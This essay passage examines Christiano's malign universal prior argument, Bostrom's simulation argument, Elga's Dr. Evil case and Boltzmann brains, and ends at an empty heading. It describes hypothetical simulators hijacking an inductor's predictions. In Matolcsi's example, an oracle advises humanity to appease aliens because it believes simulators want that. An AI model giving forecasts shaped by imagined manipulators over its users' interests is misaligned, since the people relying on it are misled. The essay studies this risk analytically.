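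One reader couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any argument of this kind, because there would always be doubt about whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy answered that this only shows how little anyone knows about metacosmology, and that people might well be convinced if it predicted the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. That is a fair point, but an inductor that knows only what we now know about metacosmology has no such evidence.

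The Cartesian flaw also has consequences that don't involve simulators. AIXI is an idealized agent that uses a form of the universal prior to choose its actions, and people often say that it fails as a model of an agent inside its own world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state several of these failures precisely and try to prove that they occur.

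### Adversaria and a trillion simulations

Wyeth at first thought that Christiano's argument was wrong. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, he called being simulated "a pure complexity penalty" on top of the physics that an inductor would otherwise infer. He calls the inductor's world Predictoria and the reasoners' world Adversaria. Anyone in Adversaria who wants to copy a record from Predictoria also has to specify Predictoria's planet, so a hypothesis that includes Adversaria seemed only to add bits.

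Dai replied that the number of simulations makes up for the detour. He supposes that both worlds have the same laws but different starting conditions, and that Adversaria's inhabitants have colonized their universe. They build a trillion full-scale physical replicas of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. Describing the original planet or a replica takes the laws, its universe's starting conditions and a pointer to its location. If these parts are about equally long in both cases, each replica gets about as much weight as the original, and together the replicas outweigh it by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

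The ceiling on headcount, which follows from the Kraft inequality, limits this argument but doesn't refute it. The replicas' combined weight can't exceed that of Adversaria itself, so if the two worlds are equally simple, the replicas' advantage can't exceed the length of the pointer to the real planet. On Hutter's figures, that pointer has at least 78 bits, so an advantage of 40 bits is possible. But if some landmark made the real planet easy to find in 30 bits, the advantage could not exceed 30, even with a trillion trillion replicas. Dai's argument also requires the replicas to be as easy to find as the original. If each took 90 bits to find instead of 78, the advantage would drop from 40 bits to 28.

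The simulators' timing matters too. If each of the trillion replicas departs from real physics at a different moment, only one is about to depart at any given time. The rest still match the real planet, so the inductor assigns a departure a probability of about one in a trillion. That probability is high only if a large share of the replicas depart at the same moment. Dai also assumes that civilizations like Predictoria's tend to become simulators. If only one in a million did, that would remove 20 of the 40 bits.

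Dai adds that the simulators can stop a replica soon after it departs and reuse its computing power for a fresh copy of the undisturbed planet. He infers that the combined weight of the replicas need not fall over time. The weight can't hold steady forever, because every new batch needs new pointers, and the weights of all pointers into Adversaria add up to at most 1. With 78-bit pointers, one batch of a trillion uses about 2^(−38) of that total, so there could be at most 2^38 equally heavy batches, or about 275 billion. That limit is too distant to matter for decisions made this century.

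Wyeth found a tighter one. An intervention at a particular moment needs a description of that moment, and fewer than 2.1 million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. An inductor in Predictoria will therefore see many easily described moments pass without interference and should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. However, description lengths grow so slowly that Wyeth thinks the fear of Adversaria could still influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

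In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, after conversations at a conference, mainly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. He now reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to one planet in Predictoria. Specifying Adversaria makes most of that pointer unnecessary, because its inhabitants care only about planets with decision makers. Wyeth doubts that its laws could take many more bits than they save. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so once its laws are given, the notion of intelligence should take few extra bits, and that notion makes the planet easy to find.

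The argument could fail if intelligence had a short definition that somebody could write directly into a program. The intended pointer could then use that definition, and going through Adversaria would only add bits. The argument also needs life in Adversaria to evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long, though Xu thinks that some late times have short descriptions. Wyeth compares the argument to that of a Cartesian dualist who infers a creator from being a thinking creature and not a rock. He used to think that Solomonoff induction would dismiss such reasoning. He now believes that the inductor would mistakenly treat running inside a robot as surprising, and that the reasoners can exploit this mistake. Even so, his best guess is that the prior isn't malign in practice.

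### Selection without reasoners

If hypotheses with reasoners save bits by skipping unimportant records, a program without reasoners could do the same. Christiano's line-by-line critic proposed one that samples from the universal prior, keeps only the records that matter to important decision makers, and prints them. It gets the whole benefit of the selection without a treacherous turn. If it is shorter than the programs with reasoners, an inductor can make the anthropic update and still predict accurately.

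The critic gave rough estimates for both, with ranges that allowed for how far each best guess might move after an hour's thought.

| What the program has to specify | Range in bits | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A world where reasoners evolve | 10–50 | 18 |
| Output that has not begun before they act | 10–30 | 18 |
| A correct guess about a channel they can control | 18–150 | 40 |
| A decision to copy the records of important inductors | 8–35 | 15 |
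| A decision to falsify them later | 1–12 | 5 |
| All five together | | 96 |
| A direct program for the selection | 18–100 | 30 |

By the best guesses, the direct program needs 66 fewer bits. Christiano thought the 20 bits for the two decisions made manipulation surprisingly rare, since they imply that only one civilization in a million would make both, though he didn't consider the figure indefensible. He also persuaded the critic to lower the estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the difference to 51 bits.

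Christiano's main answer concerns the last row. A direct program has to scan worlds for sensors whose readings guide important decisions, and "important" is hard to define in the language of physics. The reasoners only need a pattern that they can produce and a short program could find. It could be the most frequent sequence, the most energetic events in the universe or whatever is most unusual on some other scale. The reasoners then find the important decisions themselves. The program doesn't have to contain a definition of importance, because evolution produces creatures who already have one. For every version of the direct program, Christiano expects there to be a simpler search that a capable civilization could exploit, and he thinks the difference is enormous.

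The critic thought it was more like 8 to 15 bits. Worlds full of decision makers are probably mostly the same worlds as those full of messages from reasoners, so searching for one should resemble searching for the other. A broader category also isn't always easier to specify. "Prime numbers" is probably a shorter description than "numbers with fewer than six factors", even though the second group includes every prime.

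Neither Christiano nor the critic wrote out a program, so both are comparing guessed lengths. Christiano is more convincing about the search, since a definition of the most energetic event is surely shorter than any definition of an important decision. But the reasoners must also guess which search the program uses, want to produce the pattern, and succeed. The critic's 96 bits come mostly from these steps, and Christiano's point about the search reduces only some of them.

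### The part that depends on the reference machine

In another post that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists, the pseudonymous writer interstice divides the anthropic update into two parts. The first restricts attention to records that important decisions are based on, which interstice thinks a short program could do. The second, the *lexical update*, restricts attention to inductors whose reference machine favors the reasoners' own world, and interstice thinks only this part is very hard to write down.

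But the program would have to describe its own reference machine in that machine's language. Christiano thinks even simple descriptions of this kind are far longer than descriptions of the simplest worlds with life. Reasoners don't need such a description, because they can tell from their own physics which kind of machine favors them.

The lexical update can save only a limited number of bits, however hard it is to write down, because a direct program can leave it out and spread its weight over inductors with every sort of machine. If one inductor in a million to one in a billion uses the favorable kind, as Xu guesses, leaving out the update adds 20 to 30 bits to the direct program. With those bits added, the direct program would still be ahead by 21 to 31 bits on the critic's revised figures. If the reasoners instead need Christiano's 20 to 30 bits and the direct program needs the critic's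 30 before the addition, the reasoners would be ahead by 20 to 40 bits.

The lexical update also assumes that the reasoners can find the right inductors. They can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, so they would have to study users of some computable substitute. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that practical people would choose a substitute that favors fast programs. A program that has to simulate a universe until reasoners evolve before it outputs anything useful is very slow, so it would have little weight in such a substitute. The reasoners might therefore study many users and find none who favored their world. They would then have to reason about the exact prior in the abstract, and nobody has shown how much of the saving would remain.

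The choice of machine can reverse the comparison. Building our own laws of physics into the machine wouldn't help the intended hypothesis much, because P appears in both totals, but a built-in instruction that finds cameras connected to inductors would greatly shorten the intended pointer. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) includes the general result that, for any finite list of hypotheses and any prior that gives each of them some probability, some code has lengths that reproduce the prior to within a factor of two.

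A hypothesis with probability p can be given a codeword of log2(1/p) bits, rounded up, because the Kraft inequality guarantees that such codewords exist. Someone who gives the intended hypothesis 99 percent and the manipulators 1 percent can therefore use a code in which the first takes 1 bit and the second 7. Someone with the opposite opinion can swap the two codewords. So whether hypotheses with reasoners need fewer bits depends partly on the choice of machine. Christiano claims that they do on machines people would choose without this problem in mind. He supports this with intuitions about small Turing machines but has no calculation.

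### In what sense this is a selection effect

In Dai's version, the replicas matter because there are so many of them, as observers do under SIA. The anthropic update, by contrast, is closer to a change of reference class under SSA. The original class contains every place a pointer could lead, and the narrower one contains only the sensors of inductors that somebody relies on. If the original class has a quadrillion equally likely places, a given sensor has a probability of about 2^(−50). If that sensor is the only one in the narrower class, its probability becomes 1.

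Only the narrower class fits the way the data arise. Data can reach an inductor only where one exists, so nobody conditions the universal prior on observations made inside a star. The prior's formula doesn't include this requirement.

Eddington's net can show what happens when a theory leaves out a filter. Suppose half the fish in a pond are longer than six inches, and someone catches a hundred long ones without knowing that small fish slip through the net. If the pond is ordinary and the catch is random, this result has probability 2^(−100). A rival theory, that someone hides by the pond and puts long fish in the net, makes the catch certain. It will be favored over the first theory if it takes fewer than 100 extra bits to state, even though nobody is hiding there. A third theory, that small fish slip through the net, also makes the catch certain and is shorter than the second.

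The manipulator hypothesis corresponds to the person hiding by the pond, and the critic's direct program to the theory about the holes. For a net, the theory about the holes is simpler because "six-inch holes" is a short phrase. Christiano and the critic disagree about whether "a sensor that somebody's important decisions depend on" can be made nearly as short.

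## Is this the simulation argument again?

The idea that a computer in some other world might be producing your observations was familiar long before Christiano applied it to the universal prior. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gave it its standard form. Bostrom reasons from the number of simulated people, while Christiano reasons from the number of bits and has to assume that the simulators want something. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are nearly the same. If so, an inductor that expects simulators to interfere with its data may be reasoning correctly, and any mistake it is making is hard to identify.

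### Counting simulated people

Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. About 100 billion people have lived, for roughly 50 years each, and a brain may perform 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Simulating all human experience so far would therefore take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 a second, so it could simulate all of human history in one second with a millionth of its capacity. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation because they only have to look right to the people inside.

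Let p be the share of civilizations at our level that survive to build such computers and use them to simulate histories like their own. Let N be the average number of histories that each of these civilizations simulates. For every real history there are then pN simulated ones on average. If real and simulated histories contain about equally many people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

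f = pN/(pN + 1).

Suppose only one civilization in 10,000 runs any simulations, but each of those runs a million. Then pN is 100 and f is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Since N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach the required stage, almost none of those that reach it run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He divides his own confidence roughly evenly among the three.

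Bostrom uses a *bland indifference principle* to get from the fraction to your own case. If x percent of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you do, you should be x percent confident that you do. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x percent of people carry without any visible effect, where someone who hasn't been tested should be x percent confident of carrying it. He adds that if nearly everyone is in a simulation and everyone bets on being in one, nearly everyone wins. The doomsday argument needs a stronger assumption, because it treats you as a random sample of all humans even though you know roughly when you live.

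### Must every observer count equally?

Bostrom's figures for planet-sized computers come from the physics we observe. If we are in a simulation, that physics may be a poor guide to the computers outside it. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that the argument relies on our evidence about the limits of computing but requires us to have no evidence that we are flesh and blood. He sees no good reason to believe a calculation about a planet-sized computer while doubting that one has two physical hands.

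Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids the problem by first supposing that you are *not* in a simulation, so that your evidence about computers is sound. Suppose this evidence gives a 90 percent chance that nobody ever simulates people like you, and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people like you for every real one. Being real then has a relative weight of 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. By indifference, being simulated in the second case has 100 times the weight of being real in that case, so its weight is 100. The odds that you are in a simulation are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though you began by supposing that you weren't in one and thought simulations unlikely.

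This argument depends on who counts as "people like you." If they must live in a vast and mostly lifeless universe, few simulated people qualify, because simulators would save effort by making the universe only look that way. If they don't have to, you have left out evidence that you are real. Thomas tentatively suggests that your evidence may be only that the universe *looks* vast and lifeless. Thomas also argues that, contrary to common belief, finding a laboratory full of simulated worlds would not make it likelier that we live in one. If people at the ground level made 100 worlds, and people in each of those made 100 more, 99 percent of all worlds would contain no simulations, so seeing some could be evidence that your own world is real.

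Other critics reject indifference itself. Rules that spread probability evenly tend to run into Bertrand's paradox, where the answer depends on what the probability is spread over. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimeters, the chance that a side is under one centimeter is 1/2 if lengths are equally likely and 1/8 if volumes are. Bostrom believes his principle escapes the paradox because it covers only the question of which observer you are. *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws on the paradox to argue that even this narrow principle is not a basic rule of rationality, and that some reasoning about simulations may therefore fail. Christiano's computer with thick wires shows how the problem could arise, since it is one mind or two depending on whether one counts machines or layers of atoms.

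Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, examine the alternative of giving deceived observers less than an equal share. Philosophers have offered reasons to trust one's own senses, such as that nobody could inquire into anything otherwise. These reasons don't show that *other* people are undeceived. But with equal shares, you can be confident that you are undeceived only if you are confident that most people with your evidence are undeceived too. If engineers seemed close to keeping brains in vats and feeding them false experiences, then to stay confident you would have to conclude that the project would fail or that humanity would end first.

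Suppose there are 100 simulated people for every real one. If simulated people count as deceived and each gets a tenth of a real person's share, the odds of being in a simulation are 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. A discount of 10,000 would reduce the probability to about 1 percent. However, discounts can distort beliefs about ordinary chances. Suppose one person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second person wakes on Tuesday in a white room under green light and is deceived about its color. If it lands tails, the second person's room really is green.

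With a discount of ten and a version of SSA, the Monday person has 10/11 of the weight if the coin lands heads and 1/2 if it lands tails. Someone who learns that it is Monday should therefore be 20/31, or 65 percent, confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. A version of SIA brings this back to 50 percent, but it also favors crowded worlds again, as SIA does. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes answers some of the objections to equal shares. Dogramaci and colleagues report that he leans toward requiring equal shares only among observers who exist at the same time. That rule would not cover simulations that our descendants run centuries from now.

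The universal prior also weights observers unequally, giving more weight to those who are easy to locate, whether or not they are deceived. Simulators can choose where to put the observers they make.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines people who duplicate someone because of what the original will conclude, whereas Bostrom's simulators don't care what anyone concludes from their existence. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the Moon that nobody can break into, preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

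Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate, and so should surrender. The Force has changed what a rational person in the battlestation should do by building a duplicate elsewhere, without touching the battlestation itself.

Elga's argument for one half imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. The coin doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes, heads should still have a probability of 10 percent, and finding out that he is Al shouldn't change this. "Heads and Al" and "tails and Al" therefore have odds of 1 to 9. If the researchers instead let only Al wake on heads and only the duplicate wake on tails, Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" must also have odds of 1 to 9. Being Al and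 being the duplicate are then equally likely.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this derivation is circular. The last step does look vulnerable. Someone who already thought he was more likely to be Al would take waking as evidence of heads, so the claim that waking teaches him nothing seems to assume equal odds from the start. Elga, replying to a version of this worry, points out that if whoever wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will be sure of heads every time, although the coin lands tails nine times in ten.

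Elga is uneasy about one consequence, which is that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences and that he has arranged to torture if they surrender. With 998 of these brains, he should be 99.8 percent confident that he is one of them, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could answer with thousands more, and Dr. Evil with millions.

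His principle applies only to observers in the same world. He calls it absurd to give equal probability to matching observers in *different* possible worlds, because you would then have to take a world containing only one deluded brain as seriously as the ordinary one. So the principle covers simulations run in our own universe, but it doesn't determine how likely Adversaria is compared with Predictoria. That depends on the prior over worlds.

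Dr. Evil also has a choice that an inductor lacks. He surrenders because he fears torture. If he cared only about destroying the Earth, he could accept that he might be the duplicate and still refuse to surrender. An inductor outputs only its probabilities, so anyone who changes them also changes the predictions its users receive.

### The oracle's reasoning

Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. People must choose between going to war with an alien civilization and giving it the territory it demands. For each option, they ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the choice ten years later. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

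But the oracle reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its inputs would take little computing power, and that there could be millions of these for every real decision of this kind. A natural reason to run them would be to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if humanity gives in and a dissatisfied one if humanity fights, and it predicts accordingly. The oracle is in Dr. Evil's position, except that it had to infer that it has duplicates, whereas he learned of his from a message.

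Matolcsi uses the universal prior only because the universe may be infinite, and comparing real oracles with simulated ones would then require weights with a finite total. Matolcsi finds it natural to give simpler universes more weight but "very wacky" to do the same for moments within a universe. A friend who accepts such weights said that making the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for humanity's souls, since it made us easier to point at. A commenter replied that astronomers have detected particles with about 100,000 times the energy of anything in our accelerators. Matolcsi uses the weights anyway, for lack of a better option.

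On this view, it hardly matters whether life can arise in a tiny Turing machine, whether its inhabitants could reach a simple output channel, or how anyone could reason about an uncomputable prior. The simulators might live in a universe like ours and simply run more simulations. Wyeth, who rejected both arguments at the time, commented that Matolcsi's generalization was correct and welcomed it for making clear that the original argument had never rested on reliable calculations.

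### Many simulations or one that is easy to find

Under the universal prior, simulators can gain weight in two ways. Matolcsi's simulators run many simulations, while Christiano's may need only one if their world is simple and the simulation sits at a place with a short description.

Under this prior, though, the simulated share need not depend on Bostrom's N. On Hutter's figures, it takes 78 bits to find a planet and 33 more to find a person on it. Suppose each civilization that runs simulations has one planet-sized computer, which takes as many bits to find as a planet, and suppose reading its memory takes no extra bits. Picking out one of its N simulated histories then takes log2(N) more bits, so a simulated person has 1/N of a real person's weight. If each history contains one matching person, the N simulated people together weigh as much as one real person, so N cancels and the simulated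 share is p/(p + 1). If p is 1 in 10,000, the share falls from 99 percent to 0.01 percent.

Simulators who spread their work over 10,000 separate computers would bring the odds back to even, because each computer can be located in the same way as a planet. A single simulation beside a conspicuous landmark might have the same effect. So the universal prior makes infinite sums manageable, but it also changes the odds in finite worlds and makes them depend on where the simulators store their copies. The details of output channels can determine the result under the universal prior, though Matolcsi is right that they don't matter if every observer counts equally.

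### Curiosity and intent

Bostrom's simulators might be studying their ancestors or amusing themselves. Bostrom considers that they might reward or punish us, but he thinks learning we were in a simulation should change little. Studying our world in the ordinary way would still be the best guide to how the simulators have set it up, and we could go on making plans for tomorrow.

As with Dai's replicas, an inductor's forecasts would hardly change unless a large share of the simulations were about to depart from ordinary physics at the same moment. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the simulators having a purpose. Matolcsi thinks the standard simulation argument is pretty strong, but has low confidence that most simulations of the oracle exist to influence other oracles.

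Some readers objected that simulators might want anything, and that opposite demands are equally likely and cancel out. Matolcsi answered that all simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and then serves them. This seems a fair answer to the claim that the demands cancel out, but it doesn't help much with the war, where the oracle has to know which side the simulators prefer.

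The two arguments also differ in how they use evidence. Bostrom starts from what we know about computers, so Birch can ask why we should trust that knowledge. His objection doesn't apply to an inductor that uses the universal prior, because such an inductor doesn't need to learn from its surroundings how powerful computers can be. But the prior's weights aren't evidence that anyone has built a simulation. The Philosophy Defense Force really did make a duplicate, whereas the inductor takes Adversaria seriously because a short program would contain it.

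### Is the prediction a mistake?

Wyeth used to think that the universal prior handles evidence properly, so if it gives weight to simulators, we should too, and "it's not really an attack at all". In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he gives up this view because the inductor wrongly treats running inside a robot as unlikely, which leads it to favor simulators. We know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, so we don't have the inductor's reason to favor them.

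That doesn't settle the case of Matolcsi's oracle, which knows it is a computer. After it gives its advice, humanity hands over a border planet, and a farmer there asks why. The oracle explains that it is probably in a simulation made to influence oracles. The farmer asks why anybody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle replies that this would be a good point from the farmer's perspective, if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the oracle has just heard.

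Suppose that for every real crisis of this kind there are ten simulations of all humanity and a million of the oracle alone. The oracle should be 99.999 percent confident that it is in an oracle-only simulation. The farmer exists only in the real world and the ten full simulations, so the farmer's probability of being in an oracle-only one is zero. Both have applied indifference correctly, but if simulators interfere only in the oracle-only simulations, the oracle should expect the president to disapprove of the war and the farmer should expect the president to approve.

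Bostrom calculates that for most simulated people to be in single-person simulations, those simulations would have to outnumber full simulations of history by about 100 billion to one, because a full history contains about 100 billion people. But if each full history contains only one oracle, a simulated oracle is more likely than not to be simulated alone as soon as oracle-only simulations outnumber full histories.

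The probability of being in a simulation can also vary within a single life, depending on what a person is doing. Matolcsi guesses that simulators would be especially interested in how people think about simulations, and so would run many small simulations of people doing this. While writing the post, Matolcsi therefore thought it most likely that nothing in that world existed beyond the room and its occupant, but put the probability of this below 50 percent for time spent on a beach. Matolcsi didn't act differently as a result, and thinks the main mistake in the oracle story was to ask for probabilities without weighting them by how much each decision matters.

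Nearly all the oracles in the example, a million of them, correctly predict which president they will see, just as nearly everyone wins Bostrom's bet. But the people who asked the question exist only where the oracle is wrong. They wanted to know what would happen to them, and the oracle instead predicted, correctly, what an oracle with its inputs would probably see.

Even this defense of the oracle assumes that the simulations exist. An inductor that uses the universal prior gives weight to Adversaria whether or not it exists. If it doesn't, no simulated inductors see the predicted observations, and the forecast is wrong from every viewpoint. To call the forecast correct, one has to believe that all computable worlds exist and matter in proportion to their weights, as Finney did. Someone who uses the prior only as a tool for prediction has no reason to accept that.

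In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter suspected that the problem lies in how an agent makes decisions, not in its beliefs, since simulators would gain nothing by simulating an agent that won't give in to them. Another replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can follow a policy of refusing, and that this model comes from the prior. A malign hypothesis would look to the agent like any other belief about the world, so the agent wouldn't recognize it as an attack.

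A third commenter worried that if a prior gives the simulators' world too much weight, no data will correct it while the simulation matches reality. Wyeth answered that the agent learns as soon as the two differ, for instance when a promised reward doesn't arrive. A threat can go untested for longer, because simulators would carry it out only against an agent that disobeyed. The commenter pointed out that by the time the agent learns this, it may have done something it can't undo. In Matolcsi's story, for example, the oracle would find out what the president really thinks after the aliens had held the farmer's planet for ten years.

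## Do Boltzmann brains pose the same problem?

Simulated observers exist only if somebody runs the simulation, but a Boltzmann brain forms by chance, when particles in nearly empty space come together as a working brain with false memories. Under some cosmological theories, these brains vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets, so most of the observers who share your evidence would be wrong about almost everything. The universal prior provides a good answer to this problem, but that answer doesn't protect against manipulators.

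### How fluctuations could outnumber people

In the 1870s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained that entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, almost always rises because particles have far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. Entropy can still fall by chance, and the probability of such a fluctuation is proportional to e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the size of the fall. In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, and that everything we see is the aftermath of one large fluctuation. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, recount how Eddington found the flaw in this idea, which is that a fluctuation just large enough to make one thinking observer is exponentially more likely than one that makes a galaxy.

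Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how often brains would appear in a universe like ours, whose expansion is accelerating. Even after such a universe empties out, it keeps a temperature, with faint radiation carrying about 10^(−33) electronvolts per particle. A brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and making them would take the energy of about 10^66 particles of this radiation. The entropy therefore has to fall by about 10^66, and brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10^66). It makes no practical difference whether this is the rate per second or per billion years.

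If the universe ended at about its present age, the expected number of Boltzmann brains would be practically zero. If it lasted for e^(10^122) seconds, roughly the time it would take to return by chance to something like its present state, it would produce about e^(10^122) of them, because subtracting 10^66 from the exponent 10^122 hardly changes it. Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers between 10^11 and 10^124, depending mostly on how many of them advanced civilizations simulate. Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers therefore depends on whether fluctuations of this kind happen at all and whether the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years, and hardly at all on the exact definition of a brain.

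The standard model of cosmology arguably meets both conditions if the energy of empty space stays constant. Physicists have suggested several ways to avoid the problem. One is that empty space might decay into a state of lower energy before any brains form. For this to happen everywhere, about one bubble of the new state would have to form in each region the size of the visible universe during each period as long as the universe's present age. Even at that rate, Carroll puts the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth during a human lifetime at only about one in 100 million.

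Boddy, Carroll and Pollack propose instead that empty space settles into an unchanging quantum state. This state has a temperature, but nothing happens in it, so no brain ever forms. Other physicists dispute what counts as something happening in a quantum state. The proposal also fails if the region we can observe has only finitely many independent quantum states, because such a system never settles completely and its fluctuations return.

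### What the counting rules imply

Suppose a short-lived universe and a long-lived one are equally likely at first. The usual argument against the long-lived one is that a typical observer there is a Boltzmann brain, but we are not. Under SSA with all observers in the reference class, the chance of being an ordinary observer is close to 1 in the short-lived universe and about e^(−10^122) in the long-lived one. SIA cancels this difference by multiplying the long-lived universe's prior by its population.

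You can't simply take what you observe as evidence that you are an ordinary observer. Carroll imagines a debate in which a confident scientist points to her arms and legs and to the afterglow of the big bang in her telescope, then looks again a second later and finds the afterglow still there. Her colleague replies that in the long-lived universe, nearly everyone with arms, a telescope and a memory of having looked twice is a fluctuation. The same reply applies to any evidence she adds.

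The comparison should therefore use observers with exactly your evidence. Only a minute fraction of fluctuated brains have it, but there are so many brains that the number with your evidence is still about e^(10^122). SIA then more than cancels the usual argument, because it overwhelmingly favors the long-lived universe and makes you almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. SSA with the narrowest reference class leaves the odds between the universes even, so you should be about 50 percent confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. Only SSA with a wide reference class rejects the long-lived universe, because experiences as orderly as yours are a very small share of the experiences there.

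*Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes*, a forum post, asks whether Boltzmann brains belong in the reference class. If they don't, SSA doesn't count against the long-lived universe, and you can be an ordinary person living in it. Carroll thinks leaving them out is cheating, since no observer can check which kind of observer they are. He also distrusts the wide class, citing an argument from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that life arose on Jupiter and led to a trillion intelligent inhabitants. With a wide class, the fact that we are human would make us about 99 percent sure, before anybody had looked, that those inhabitants don't exist.

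### Evidence that undermines itself

Carroll's own objection to the long-lived universe develops an idea of the philosopher David Albert. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics papers and telescopes formed by chance. But those memories are your only reason to believe in a universe that produces Boltzmann brains, so if you conclude that you are one, you must give up the reasoning that led you there. Carroll calls a theory with this problem *cognitively unstable*, because it can't be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving it a prior probability of about zero, though the instability doesn't prove it false. He applies this to the whole cosmological model, not just to the idea that we are among its Boltzmann brains.

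In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) agrees that these theories are unstable but sees no need for a special rule against them, since ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion.

In Elga's example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you believe contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which describes a drug called Labelscramble that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you took the drug, you can't trust the label, and if you didn't, you apparently should trust it and conclude that you did. So you seem unable to settle on either belief.

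A Bayesian can easily settle on one. If you knew beforehand that the bottle was accurately labeled, that there was no other hallucinogen around, and that your eyesight was otherwise perfect, you should be certain that you took Labelscramble, because you would see those words only if you had. This conclusion relies on what you knew before you looked and doesn't require you to trust your eyes now.

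With different background knowledge, the same label is evidence against having taken Labelscramble. Suppose the drug makes you hallucinate 100 random characters, while a careless pharmacist would print the label of a random real drug. With 27 possible characters, a hallucination would produce this exact text about once in 10^143 cases. If there are 20,000 drugs, the pharmacist would print it once in 20,000 cases, so the pharmacist's error is the more likely explanation.

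Elga applies this second version to Boltzmann brains, as Page and others had done. Fluctuated brains could have a far wider range of experiences than people do, and almost all of those experiences would be chaotic. Your particular orderly experience is therefore much more likely if you are an ordinary person in a small universe. Even very strong astronomical evidence for a large universe might not make you believe that you are a Boltzmann brain, because it would also raise the probability of other odd explanations, such as a conspiracy of actors. If being a Boltzmann brain turned out to be the best explanation, you could believe it based on those likelihoods without contradicting yourself.

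This is a convincing reply to the charge of instability but a less complete reply to the problem. Elga acknowledges that his calculation assumes an updating rule in the spirit of SSA. Under SIA, the enormous number of brains makes up for how rarely each one has your experience. He also considers people who reject giving equal weight to observers with the same evidence. They can believe in the large universe and remain confident that they are human, so instability doesn't arise for them either.

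### What the second law takes for granted

Cognitive instability depends on whether we can trust our memories. The usual physical explanation of why we can relies on the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy rises, but our evidence for that law consists of records of past experiments, which we must also trust. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, try to separate the assumptions in this circular reasoning. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process that behaves the same way in both directions of time.

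A hundred coins on a table can serve as a model of the universe. Every minute, somebody picks one at random and tosses it, and this has gone on for a very long time. At noon, 80 coins show heads. If that is all you know, the expected number of heads is about 66 at both eleven and one o'clock, so the unusual arrangement most likely arose by chance shortly before noon and will soon disappear. If you also know that all 100 coins showed heads at 11:10, the expected number falls steadily from 100 at that time to 80 at noon, and the 80 heads are what remains of an earlier, more orderly state.

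The argument for Boltzmann brains uses only the universe's present low entropy. The usual argument for the second law uses only the still lower entropy just after the big bang. Wolpert and colleagues point out that both arguments rely on a single moment, and that the laws of physics don't determine which moment to use. They think a Bayesian should use all the data she trusts, and only that data. If she trusts the evidence for both the big bang and the present entropy, the Boltzmann brain hypothesis fails, at least for suitable values of the two entropies. They add that before astronomers had evidence of a big bang, scientists who knew only the present entropy should arguably have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains.

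Trusting the data still means assuming that records are reliable. Under this assumption, the records support the laws of physics and rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Dropping it removes the evidence for those laws, which leaves no reason to believe in Boltzmann brains either. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that cognitive instability defeats one argument for the hypothesis but doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, and they take no side on whether it is true.

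### Pointing into noise

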